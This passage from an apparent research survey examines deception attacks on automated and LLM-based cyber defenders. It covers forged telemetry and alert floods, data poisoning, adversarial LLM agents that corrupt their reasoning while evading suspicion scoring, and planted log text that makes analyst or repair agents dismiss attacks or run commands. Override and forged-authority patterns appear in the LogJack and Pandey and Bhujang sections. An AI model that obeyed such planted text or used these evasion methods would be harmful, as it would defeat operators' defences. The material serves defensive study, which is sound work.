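*AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that redundancy built for random faults fails against coordinated deception. Designers of drone teams rely on spare members, local decisions and replanning to absorb the noisy sensors, lost messages and occasional breakdowns they expect. This works when errors are mostly unrelated to one another and to the team's plans, because such errors tend to average out.

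Errors that an attacker coordinates need not average out. Each false observation can be small enough to look plausible to the agent that receives it, so none has a reason to raise an alarm. The team's tolerance for noise also lets it carry on despite the deception. The attacker can save its false observations for moments when the team replans, hands over a task or changes roles, because a small error then may decide which agent covers which area.

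The errors can also accumulate. Agents act on distorted estimates and then update them from the results, so an early mistake carries over into later decisions. An attacker that also uses a learning system can observe how the team corrects itself and adapt the deception.

If an attacker delays one message while two drones are handing over a patrol area, each drone may conclude that the other is covering the area. Neither would then be watching it, even though both have working sensors and follow their rules. Testing either drone alone would find no fault, so Imani and Lan want designers to test whether the team's commitments are still consistent with each other.

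The position paper reports no experiments, so its claim that such teams break down abruptly remains a prediction. It also slightly overstates the contrast with accidents, because a shared fault can correlate errors without any attacker. Redundancy still has some value against deception, since in the sensor vote it determined how many sensors the attacker had to capture. The argument is strongest as a warning that failure rates measured under random faults are poor estimates of failure rates under attack, because the attacker decides when and where the errors occur.

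### What a disagreement reveals

A defender rarely observes the cause of a problem. It may see only that a partner's report disagrees with its own. Suppose that 1% of partners are compromised, that a compromised partner disagrees 90% of the time, and that an honest one disagrees 5% of the time because of noise or faults. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a partner who disagrees is compromised:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

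Out of 10,000 partners, 90 of the 100 compromised ones would disagree, but so would 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. If a defender excluded every partner at the first disagreement, about 85% of the partners it excluded would be honest.

A second disagreement raises the chance that the partner is compromised to about 77%, provided that an honest partner's errors are independent. This increase can end cooperation. In the unanimous group of five from the previous section, a defender that gives each of three partners a 90% chance of joining leaves once it puts the fourth partner's chance below about 55%. If honest partners always join and compromised ones never do, the fourth partner's chance is 85% after one disagreement and 23% after two, so the defender stays after the first and leaves after the second.

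Assuming that disagreements are independent is risky, because a badly calibrated sensor will disagree again tomorrow for the same reason as today. If the 5% consists of honest partners with permanent faults, repeated disagreements leave the chance of compromise near 15%. A defender that treats each disagreement as fresh evidence will then exclude honest partners with great confidence.

The share of compromised partners and the rate at which honest partners disagree matter as much. If 10% of partners were compromised, a single disagreement would mean a 67% chance of compromise. If instead honest partners disagreed 20% of the time, it would mean only about a 4% chance. Honest partners that run on language models may disagree often. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that such agents invent answers,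 lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence and react to small changes in wording. They add that these failures remain hard to characterise scientifically. A defender may therefore have no reliable figure for how often honest partners disagree.

An attacker can also lower the 90% by making a compromised partner disagree less often. If the partner disagrees only 10% of the time, one disagreement raises the suspicion against it from 1% to just 2%. *DART* (2026), a reputation system for language-model agents, includes similar attackers in its simulations. Three malicious agents join 19 honest ones and behave well until round 30 to build trust. One then corrupts all its work, while the other two corrupt 70% and 60% of theirs.

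Access records may not show whether an attacker caused the failure either. Of the eleven intentional failures that Kumar and colleagues list, seven involve no breach of access rules in the traditional sense. The attacker sends input through the same channel as everyone else, and only the content is hostile.

### Careless agents and moderate adversaries

Xu and Ounis tested whether the content of messages reveals attackers. Language-model agents judged whether evidence supported climate claims, refuted them or was insufficient, and each agent explained its verdict. Two agents in each group of ten were adversaries. They gave the same verdict as most of the honest agents and cited real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning. Some quietly widened or narrowed a conclusion, for example by changing the period it covered. Others substituted an argument that the evidence did not support. Half the attacks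 also imitated the honest agents' style.

The researchers compared several methods for scoring how suspicious an explanation was. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest explanation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of attacks each method caught when it was set to wrongly flag 5% of honest explanations.

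| Method | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning, according to a trained text model | 0.62–0.74 | 0–8% |
| Overlap in cited evidence | 0.55–0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.78–0.88 | 10–50% |
| Overlap with the group's common words | 0.87–0.98 | 38–80% |

The text model failed because the honest agents' explanations varied so much. It measured each explanation's distance from the centre of the honest ones, as an angle in radians. In a smaller set of 80 honest explanations and 40 attacks, a tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 from the centre, while the typical attack was between 0.58 and 0.85 from it. Any cut-off loose enough to accept nine in ten honest explanations would also have accepted most of the attacks.

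The judge's scores for honest explanations and attacks also overlapped. GPT-4o rated how well the evidence supported each explanation, from 0 to 10, without knowing who wrote it. It gave a score of at least 8 to 82% of honest explanations and 20% of attacks. One honest explanation scored 2 because it cited no evidence. Xu and Ounis conclude that no instrument they tried could distinguish the output of "hurried or lazy" honest agents from that of "a temperate adversary", meaning one that corrupts its reasoning only moderately.

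The researchers' own results support a weaker conclusion. Counting shared words separated the two groups fairly well and caught up to 80% of one kind of attack. An attacker could probably defeat this method by reusing the honest agents' words while reversing their meaning, but the researchers did not test that. They also did not test honest agents instructed to be careless. The description rests on scores from a single judge, which the researchers had not checked against human ratings. The judge scored only the smaller set of attacks, all written by GPT-4o-mini.

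The overlap also depends on how the agents must answer. In a further test on eight tasks, which also used cruder attacks, the researchers replaced free explanations with answers of at most six words. The typical honest answer's distance from the centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02, while the typical attack's stayed near 0.68. Despite this wider gap, the share of attacks caught by the text model rose only from 38% to 50%, and the share caught by word count fell from 81% to 50%.

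### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a power cut breaks the link between two defenders, and one of them falls back to guarding its own zone. An attacker who was waiting for such a moment then breaks in. The withdrawal is still accidental, because the attacker produced none of the observations that led the defender to withdraw.

Suppose a power failure cuts the link between a defender and its partner, and an attacker forges log entries that blame the silence on a compromise of the partner. When the power returns, the defender reads the entries and keeps the partner excluded. The withdrawal was accidental while the link was down, but became induced when the forged entries were the only reason it continued. An investigator therefore has to establish why the defender did not resume coordination as well as why it withdrew.

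The cause is harder to identify when the forged entries arrive at the same moment as the power cut and either alone would make the defender leave. The defender would still have left if one of them had been absent, so the test in the definition fails to identify a cause. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. If the defender follows a playbook, its records may show which signal triggered the response, which can settle the question. If it uses a learned policy that weighs all its inputs together, there may be no single trigger to identify, and "mixed cause" is then the more accurate label.

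An attacker can also exploit a flaw that first caused an accidental false alarm. For example, a detector might mistake a nightly backup for ransomware, because both rewrite thousands of files, and isolate the file server. An attacker with an ordinary user's access who hears about this could rewrite files in the same pattern the next afternoon and trigger a second isolation. The first isolation is accidental and the second is induced, although the flaw and the alert are identical, so the distinction applies to each event rather than to the flaw.

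Repairing the detector would prevent both accidental failures and those caused by an attacker. If the operator decides not to repair it, the cause matters, because an hour's isolation once a month may be tolerable as an accident, but an attacker can repeat it daily or time it to coincide with a theft.

Finally, an intruder may cause a withdrawal without deceiving the defender. If a clumsy break-in sets off a correct alert and the defender isolates the affected computer, the withdrawal is not induced in the sense used here, because the defender identified the threat correctly. It would be induced if the intruder staged the same activity to make the defender attribute it to a healthy partner.

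## Forged measurements and alerts

An intruder who stages an attack to frame a healthy partner must do so through data the defender reads. Much of this data is structured: connection counts, records of which computer contacted which, and alerts. Distorting current observations makes the defender act wrongly now. Planting false records in the data it learns from makes it misread later observations, even accurate ones. An attacker can also act out of character so that the defender misjudges the attacker's aims and guards the wrong things.

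### Floods of invented alerts

An early form of the attack buried real alerts under false ones. Around 2001, tools called Stick and Snot read the published rules of Snort, a free intrusion detection system, and sent packets that matched them. Snort then reported attacks that nobody had carried out. Suppose a team can check 100 alerts a day, and its detectors normally raise 100 a day, of which 10 are real. If a flood adds 9,900 alerts a day that look the same, the team will find a real one about once every ten days.

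The senders could forge their source addresses because they needed no reply. Snort's developers responded by adding an option to ignore packets outside an established connection. A sender with a forged address normally can't establish a connection, because the reply goes to the address's real owner. Senders could still launch floods over protocols that have no connections, or from real addresses.

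Software that can process 10,000 alerts may also act on all of them. If an intrusion prevention system blocks the apparent source of every alert, an attacker can make it cut off a partner by sending a single convincing packet with the partner's address forged as the source.

### The observation attack

In an observation attack, the defender's policy π chooses its action aₜ at time t from a disturbed version of the observation oₜ:

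aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ + δₜ), with ‖δₜ‖ₚ ≤ ε

sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". δₜ lists the attacker's changes to the numbers in the observation, and ε limits their size. The second line contains the true state sₜ without any disturbance, so the attack changes nothing in the network directly and does damage only through the action it provokes.

The value of p determines how to measure size. With p = ∞, ε limits the largest single change, as in the robot-hand attack by Zhu and colleagues, which changed each number by at most 0.06. With p = 1, it limits the sum of all changes, and with p = 2, it limits the square root of the sum of their squares.

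Such bounds are common in research on image recognition, where a small ε keeps the changes too faint for people to notice. They fit network data less well, because many of a CAGE 4 defender's inputs are single bits, which can only change by 1. With p = ∞, an ε below 1 rules out any false alert, while an ε of 1 lets the attacker falsify every bit at once. With p = 1, an ε of 3 allows three false bits. For data like this, the number of false alerts is a clearer limit than their size.

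Counters move in whole steps, often in only one direction. If a defender divides the number of failed logins by 50 before using it, an ε of 0.1 means five logins. An outsider can add five by typing wrong passwords, but can't remove five without controlling the machine that counts them. Values must also be consistent with one another. Every internet packet has a header of at least 20 bytes, so a record of ten packets totalling only 100 bytes is clearly false.

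An outsider who scans or attacks computers in CAGE 4 can change the bits that report suspicious activity, but not the mission phase, the zone's identity or the firewall settings. A test that lets δₜ change every value slightly can therefore include disturbances that no attacker could produce. It can also leave out a forged alert because the change is too large, even though an attacker may need only one packet to produce it.

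### Distracting a trained defender

An attacker with no access to the sensors can't set δₜ. It can only act on the network and let the defender observe the results. In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer (2024) tested what such an attacker can achieve.

The setting was the second CAGE challenge, a simulated company network of 13 computers. The attacker starts on one office computer and tries to take the company's operational server offline. As in CAGE 4, the defender can restore computers and plant decoys. Meijer trained it for four million steps against the two scripted attackers that come with the challenge. B-line is given the network layout and heads straight for the server, while Meander explores each part of the network on the way.

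Meijer then stopped the defender's learning and trained a new attacker against it. This attacker had no knowledge of the defender's inner workings and could not alter its observations. It also had to follow the simulator's rules, such as scanning a computer before breaking into it. It first trained for 600,000 steps against a defender that only watched, because it struggled to learn valid attacks against one that fought back. It then trained for another two million steps against the trained defender. The table gives the results of 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

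| Attacker | Server stayed online | Attacker gained full control of server | Defender's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 100% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Meander | 100% | 0% | −27.5 |
| B-line | 99.7% | 0.5% | −23.4 |
| Learned | 59.4% | 99.7% | −119.3 |

The learned attacker almost always took over the server, and the defender often saved it only by restoring it in the same step that the attacker tried to shut it down. The server stayed online in 49.4% of 150-step episodes.

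Meijer found that the attacker used a distraction in some episodes. When the attacker held a valuable computer that the defender was likely to restore, the attacker retook full control of an office computer. The defender dealt with the office computer, which gave the attacker one more step to reach the server. The defender's information was accurate, because the attacker had retaken that computer, but the attacker had chosen what the defender would see and when.

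The results suggest that the defender coped badly with an unfamiliar attacker, but they are weaker evidence that deception was the reason. Meijer found it hard to tell deceptive moves from badly learned ones, and about 7% of the attacker's actions were invalid. Meijer could have tested the effect of deception directly by hiding the distracting signals from the defender and checking whether it kept the server online more often. The defender was also of average strength, close to the 12th-ranked entry in the original challenge, and Meijer did not test the winning entries. The attacker needed long practice against this exact defender, which is realistic mainly if the defender is a product that attackers can also buy.

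The defender never withdrew, but it spent its effort in the wrong place. Attackers trained with earlier reward settings often got stuck breaking into the same computer while the defender kept restoring it. Meijer changed the rewards because attackers caught in this loop never reached the server. The loop might have been enough for an adversary like Hirota's, who gains from disruption itself.

### Shadow-Jitter

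An attacker who already has a foothold can alter some telemetry directly. Zhang and colleagues define an attack of this kind, Shadow-Jitter, as the threat that their defence framework, C-MADF, should withstand. Four numbers describe its strength:

(ε, κ, Δmax, ρ)

ε limits the disturbance as before. κ is the largest share of the telemetry features that the attacker controls, and Δmax is the longest delay it can add to a reading. ρ limits the false records it can slip into the historical data, as a proportion of that data. The attacker uses these powers to make unrelated events look connected. For instance, it could delay the log entry of a routine login until just before a large file transfer, so that the two together resemble a theft.

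C-MADF tries to prevent this by learning which events cause which. It starts by linking every pair of variables in past telemetry, then removes the link between any two that are independent once it accounts for other variables. It uses the remaining links to build a roadmap of permitted steps. The roadmap requires the system to collect evidence after a first alert before it takes a countermeasure.

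Two learned policies then choose among the permitted steps. The "Blue" policy earns most of its reward by stopping threats. The "Red" policy, which despite its name does not play the attacker, earns most of its reward by opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. A person takes over if the two policies disagree too much or if a score for the decision's clarity, completeness and confidence is too low.

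The causal model should expose crude forgeries, such as heavy traffic from a computer on which no program is active. The defence relies on the Red policy, which looks for harmless explanations, to catch forgeries that fit the model. Both checks assume that the attacker can't control every sensor, so at least one source of telemetry remains trustworthy. If the attacker inflates the traffic counts, an accurate process log will contradict them. But the defender still has to work out which source is accurate, and the assumption doesn't help with that.

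Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a collection of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. The system raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. The rate was 59.4% without the causal model and 21.2% without the Red policy, so both parts seem to matter for ordinary false alarms. But the evaluation gives no value for any of Shadow-Jitter's four strengths, and it mentions the attack only in a chart caption.

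C-MADF's 1.8% false-positive rate and reported precision together imply that about 85% of the test records were attacks. On a network where attacks made up 1% of the records, the same error rates would make about 65% of C-MADF's alarms false.

C-MADF's proofs guarantee less than they seem to. One shows that the framework's checks can't increase the number of unjustified countermeasures. That is true of any check that can only veto an action, and it doesn't limit how many real attacks go unanswered. Another proof limits the rise in false alarms to the total variation distance between normal and disturbed telemetry, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between the two. Tiny changes can raise this distance to its maximum of 1. For example, this happens if normal readings are always whole numbers and the attacker adds 0.01 to each, and the proof then allows any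 number of false alarms.

Passing doubtful cases to people gives attackers another opening. An attacker who can make the two policies disagree stops the automatic response without having to trigger a false isolation. Zhang and colleagues expect many such cases in a long attack, so they suggest a "fatigue budget" that caps how many each analyst receives and postpones those that look less risky. Much as in the floods of 2001, an attacker could try to fill that budget with fake cases that look serious, so that a real case that looks less risky has to wait.

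### Forged and missing records

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of forged records. The system reconstructs an attack from logs that the intruder has partly erased. A language model proposes a missing step, such as a program opening a connection, and a conventional program then searches the surviving telemetry for a record that confirms it. For a connection, the addresses, ports and protocol must match exactly and the times must be close. Steps without a match use up a budget, and when it runs out, the system stops and reports insufficient evidence.

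The researchers tested attackers who knew how the system worked, using data recorded on 32 Windows computers. In the baseline, they had already suppressed 30% of the targeted log records. One attacker forged connection records to match steps that never happened, adding the equivalent of 5% of a computer's daily total. Another deleted some of the records Windows makes when a program starts. In the table, precision is the share of reconstructed steps that really occurred, and recall is the share of real steps the system found.

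| Attack | Precision | Recall | Investigations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the baseline | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| Forged connections | 81.7% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| 10% of program starts deleted | 88.2% | 76.9% | 22.4% |
| 30% deleted | 84.5% | 65.7% | 41.0% |
| 50% deleted | 80.8% | 47.2% | 68.5% |
| Forged connections and 30% deleted | 76.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |

The forged connections raised false steps from about 10 in every 100 to about 18, while the system found almost as many real steps as before. The finished report would therefore give a nearly complete account of the attack, with more innocent events mixed in. If some of those events involved a healthy computer, its operator might isolate it.

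Zhao and colleagues write that checking several sources "partially absorbed" the forgeries, but they did not repeat the test without the check, so how much precision it recovered is unknown. In the nearest comparison, which involved no forged connections, the language model reviewed its own proposals in place of the conventional program, and precision on the same data was 64.3%. The check therefore added about 26 points when the surviving records were genuine, and the forgeries lowered precision by 8.7 points.

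This loss occurs partly because a step passes if any one surviving record confirms it, so a single good forgery is enough. Requiring confirmation from two independent sources would force the attacker to forge records from both. But it would also help an attacker who deletes records, because real steps would more often lack a second confirmation.

Two of the researchers' conclusions don't match their results. Deleting half the program starts lowered precision by 9.6 points, more than forged connections did, yet the researchers call forged connections the sharpest attack on precision. The deletions also raised the share of reconstructed paths with an impossible step, such as an effect that precedes its cause, from 7.0% to 14.7%, although the researchers write that such deletions do not raise it.

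The last column of the table shows the result closest to an induced withdrawal. An attacker who deleted half of one type of record raised the share of investigations that stopped from 15.3% to 68.5%. The system was designed to admit ignorance rather than invent a story, and stopping was probably right in many of these cases. The attacker still benefits, because the investigation ends or waits for a person. The tests did not measure how much harm the delay causes. They also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a better model might fill more of the gaps.

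### Corrupting what the defender learns from

Deleting or forging a record affects the case at hand. If the attacker corrupts the data from which the defender learns, the effect lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues write the corrupted data set as the original D plus false records:

D̃ = D ∪ D_poison, with |D_poison| / |D| ≤ ρ

With a million genuine records and a ρ of 1%, the attacker can add 10,000 false ones. It might spend weeks producing heavy traffic whenever the nightly backup runs, so that the defender learns to attribute heavy traffic at that hour to the backup. A theft at the same hour would then look normal, even though every sensor reported it accurately. The attacker could similarly teach the defender that a partner's routine maintenance tends to precede break-ins.

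This threat is awkward for C-MADF because the causal model meant to filter out false telemetry is itself learned from telemetry. Zhang and colleagues recommend relearning the model weekly in stable parts of a network and daily in parts that change quickly. Frequent relearning keeps the model current but also gives the attacker more chances to influence it. They propose testing each new model on known attacks and known harmless activity before using it, but leave the effect of sustained poisoning to future work.

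Zhao and colleagues tested a related attack on HunterAgent, which learns how long ordinary computer operations take and treats long gaps between supposed steps of an attack as suspicious. The attacker slowed these operations on the target computer by one standard deviation, so that longer gaps seemed normal. Precision fell from 90.4% to 86.0% and recall from 81.5% to 78.6%. The researchers consider this the subtlest of their attacks, but expect operators who monitor the average delay to notice it.

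### Pretending to want something else

A defender may also learn what its opponent wants. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies this in Stackelberg security games, which airports and coast guards have used to schedule patrols. The defender commits to guarding each target with a certain probability. The attacker works out these probabilities by watching, then attacks the target it expects to gain most from.

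In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failure. If the guard is at A with probability c and at B otherwise, the attacker can expect 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B. The defender does best where these are equal:

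3(1 − c) = c, so c = 3/4

Each target is then worth 0.75 to the attacker. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so it attacks A. The defender's expected loss is 0.25.

A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can learn them by trying different schedules and watching which target the attacker chooses. Suppose the attacker always chooses as if A were worth only 1. The defender then solves 1 − c = c and guards each target half the time. The attacker again attacks A, which is still consistent with A being worth 1 to it.

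| Attacker's behaviour | Time guard spends at A | Attacker's real gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| As if A were worth 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued A at 1 would do exactly the same.

Guarding each target half the time is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case result. The defender can find it without any information about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in every game of this type, one of the attacker's best lies is to pretend to want exactly what hurts the defender most, which leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy leaves no target completely unguarded or completely safe, all of the attacker's best lies have this effect.

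The proof relies on a limit to what any lie can achieve. If the defender guards target i with probability cᵢ, it can expect

cᵢrᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)pᵢ

where rᵢ is its payoff if the attack fails and pᵢ its payoff if the attack succeeds. Let ū be the most it can guarantee itself whatever the attacker wants. No lie can make the defender accept less than ū, so the target that the attacker ends up attacking always has a guard with probability of at least (ū − pᵢ)/(rᵢ − pᵢ), or zero if that is negative. The attacker prefers as little protection as possible, and the maximin strategy can give every target exactly this minimum. The attacker then only has to pick the target it really likes best.

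The result depends on the attacker keeping up its pretence indefinitely. Gan and colleagues also leave out both sides' losses while the defender is learning, reasoning that this phase is short. A real intruder would have to pass up attractive targets during that phase, which might not be worthwhile for one planning a single theft.

To make lying less attractive, the defender can depart slightly from the schedule it has learned. Gan and colleagues give the example of guarding B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker pretending to value both targets equally must now attack B, which earns it only 0.51, less than honesty earned it before. But always making this adjustment would backfire. An attacker could pretend that A was worth 99. The defender would learn to guard A 99% of the time and B 1%, then adjust by not guarding B at all. The attacker could then attack B without contradicting its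 pretence and succeed every time. The defender would lose 1, twice as much as from the original lie. Gan and colleagues use the adjustment only to introduce a method for computing the best response to every possible pretence, and they report that this method clearly improves the defender's results in randomly generated games.

The deceived defender resembles a hunter in a stag hunt who gives up the stag for a hare. In both cases, false signals lead to a cautious choice that was available from the start, and the defender loses the benefit of information it could have used. But this defender has no partners to abandon and goes on guarding both targets. Its expected result also cannot fall below ū while it follows the learned schedule and the attacker keeps up the pretence. The safe payoff in the stag hunt similarly protects a defender that leaves, but not the partners who stay and fail without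 it.

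## False evidence written into logs and files

An attacker can convey little through connection counts and alert flags, but logs also contain free text. A web server records the URL each visitor requests, the browser name sent with the request, and often any username entered at login, even if the login fails. Anyone who can reach the server can therefore write a sentence into its log. A language model reading the log interprets what the sentence means, while a signature-based system only checks it against known patterns.

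A model that reads logs is vulnerable because it receives its operator's instructions and the log entries together as text. Labels can separate the two, but the model still has to infer from the meaning what to obey and what to treat as evidence. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) note in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the attacker doesn't have to lure the model to a prepared web page, because the server logs the attacker's text by design. One request can carry both a break-in attempt and the words meant to hide it. The attacker needs no password and only has to suspect that a language model reads the logs.

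### Instructions and false statements

False evidence written into a log or file misstates a fact and leaves the language model to infer what to do. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged log entry recording that someone has already dealt with an intrusion. An agent that accepts the entry may close its investigation, even though the entry contains no instruction to stop. Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, hides instructions in data that the model reads as part of its task, such as an order to mark an alert as harmless.

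A filter can search a log for commands, which rarely belong there, but it can't detect a false report of a repair in the same way, because a true report would look identical. The defender would have to check the report against another source. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences target injected commands.

Many attacks mix false evidence with instructions. For example, an attacker can end a log entry with a forged verdict, which imitates the answer the model is supposed to produce but contains no instruction.

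### Making an analyst model dismiss an attack

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The first was an order to ignore earlier instructions. The second claimed authority, for instance by posing as a note from a security administrator who had approved the entry. The third imitated the log's layout, closing the entry early and adding a forged verdict. The fourth was an order disguised as encoded data.

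The model had to label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each combination of text, task and defence, it processed 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones, all artificial. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry harmless, wrote a summary that omitted or played down the attack, or advised against acting on it.

The simplest defence put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. A second version added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. A third kept the tags and warning but replaced the filter with a fixed list of permitted answers. The table gives the success rate of the planted text that worked best in each case, with a margin of error of about 7 to 9 points.

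| Defence | Labelling | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags and warning | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags, warning and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags, warning and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang instead average over all four kinds of text, including two that rarely worked and that a competent attacker would not use. Their average falls from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% with the three defences, and is lowest for fixed answers. If the attacker picks the best text for each task, the averages are 68%, 43%, 26% and 30% in the same order, so fixed answers do no better than the phrase filter.

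Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers even seems to have helped one attack. The false claim of authority made the model mislabel 15% of malicious entries when only tags and a warning were used, and 33% when the model also had to choose from a fixed list. The researchers suggest that a forged authority has more influence when the model has few answers to choose from.

The forged verdict worked best on summaries. The undefended summaries it affected left the attack out or played it down. By the researchers' count, none explicitly called the entry harmless, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them. That count may be too low, because the one summary the researchers quote does say that the entry was classified as benign.

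The direct order to ignore instructions never worked on the labelling task and worked at most 15% of the time on the others. The researchers' simulator, calibrated on earlier studies, had predicted a 92% success rate against the undefended model. Developers have probably trained their models against this well-known trick. Results like these go out of date quickly, and newer models may also resist the texts that fooled GPT-4o-mini.

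The experiment did not include malicious entries without planted text. The failed attacks are a rough substitute for this comparison, since the model rarely missed an attack when the planted text was ineffective, although such conspicuous text may itself have made the model suspicious. All the rates cover only malicious entries, so they don't show whether the defences caused more false alarms.

If a block needs every defender, a single model can defeat it by classifying a real attack as harmless and recommending "no action", even though that model hasn't left its group.

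### Making an agent carry out the wrong repair

Some language models also act on what they read. Companies use them in IT operations to diagnose and repair failed services. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 11.1.25* (2025), the security researcher Dario Pasquini says this software supports or replaces human operators. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that false telemetry can make such an agent harm the system it maintains. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) gives the example of an agent that replaces a software package with an older, vulnerable version.

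Their tool, AIOpsDoom, automates the whole attack. According to CyberWire Daily, it explores the target, sends it many unusual inputs and uses a language model to write the false telemetry. It needs no prior knowledge of the target and succeeded against some tools designed to stop prompt injection. The false telemetry contains what looks like a solution to the incident the agent has to resolve. The researchers call this method "adversarial reward-hacking".

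Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. According to CyberWire Daily, it reliably blocks these attacks without making the agent worse at its normal work, though this is the developers' claim about attacks they designed themselves. Cleaning may also suit a repair agent better than a security analyst, because an analyst may need a visitor's exact words as evidence of the attack, while a repair agent can often diagnose a fault without them.

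*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents obey commands planted in cloud logs. The test used 32 malicious records, such as error messages and incident reports, each containing a command disguised as part of a repair. An ordinary user may be able to plant such text, because applications often copy the input that caused an error into the error message. Shah tested eight models on each record five times under each of three prompts, for a total of 160 trials per model and prompt. Ten harmless records served as a comparison. The software intercepted the agents' commands, so none ran.

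The "active" prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt instructed it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the "encouraged" prompt instructed it to carry out any fix it identified. The first three columns of figures in the table come from the active prompt.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records | Ran the planted command under passive prompt |
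|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless records, so the attack explains only part of its high score. Claude Opus 4.6 ran them about as often on harmless records as on malicious ones, although it did sometimes copy the planted command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied one, but it chose dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials with malicious records and in none with harmless records. It identified the planted text as suspicious in 72% of the malicious trials, so noticing an attack didn't always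 prevent the attack from influencing its actions. Shah classifies commands as dangerous using a list of text patterns that nobody has validated, so some of these commands may have been reasonable.

Six of the malicious records were designed to make the agent run the attacker's code. Under the active prompt, six of the eight models complied at least once, while the two Claude models never did. The encouraged prompt raised GPT-4o's compliance count from 22 to 28 out of 30 but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19, so urging an agent to act didn't always make it more likely to comply.

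GPT-4o rejected a record with an obvious override in all five trials, but obeyed a record that disguised the override by citing a fictitious company procedure, also in all five. Microsoft's filter and an open-source one each flagged only one of the 32 records, and Google's flagged none, although all three detected the same text when Shah removed the log around it.

The passive prompt was the most effective protection Shah tested, but it works by taking away the agent's power to respond, and that power is the reason for automating a defence. Many operators already accept this trade-off. Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive agents often need human approval for their actions, while offensive agents are more autonomous. Approval limits the direct damage, but the approver may be relying on a summary written by the same model, and summaries were the weakest point in Pandey and Bhujang's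 test.

None of this work directly measured whether an attacker can make a defence system withdraw from coordination. The planted commands were meant to gain higher privileges, steal data or take control of the machine. An attacker could also plant a command to isolate a server or block a partner, but Shah did not test one.

### Decoys and fake results

Golinelli and colleagues tested whether misleading material can derail an agent without attacking its instructions. In their hacking challenges, agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable website and recover a hidden string, called the flag. These agents were attackers, so the results apply only indirectly to defenders, but both must investigate a system through material that an opponent may have written.

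Six models first attempted 11 unaltered challenges. They captured the flag in 136 of 330 attempts (41%) with the standard prompt. The researchers then added 14 traps to the websites, one at a time. Some pointed to a fake administration page or a decoy file, while others displayed a false result or an incorrect flag format. The original vulnerability and its solution stayed the same.

The researchers excluded four challenges that the models had rarely solved, ran the traps on the other seven, and reported results for the five with the highest success rates. They tested three models on all 14 traps but tested GPT-5 on only the five most harmful ones because of the expense, so its results are not comparable with the others.

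Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working out its answer. Successful attempts on the unaltered challenges usually took 10 to 30 turns, so a trap could double the number of turns. On a simple challenge, one false error page raised the number of turns Gemma-4 31B needed from about 10 to 49, though it kept a perfect score. On a harder challenge, the same page cut DeepSeek-V4 Flash's successes from five in five attempts to two.

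The effect on success varied much more. Gemma lost almost none of its successes, while GPT-OSS 120B typically lost half to two thirds to the most harmful kinds of trap. The traps harmed GPT-OSS far more than DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had captured 24 of 55 flags on the unaltered challenges and GPT-OSS had captured 23. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that models that do better on unaltered challenges also resist deception better.

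The records of which agents followed a decoy suggest another explanation.

| Model | Attempts that followed a decoy | Success after following one | Success otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
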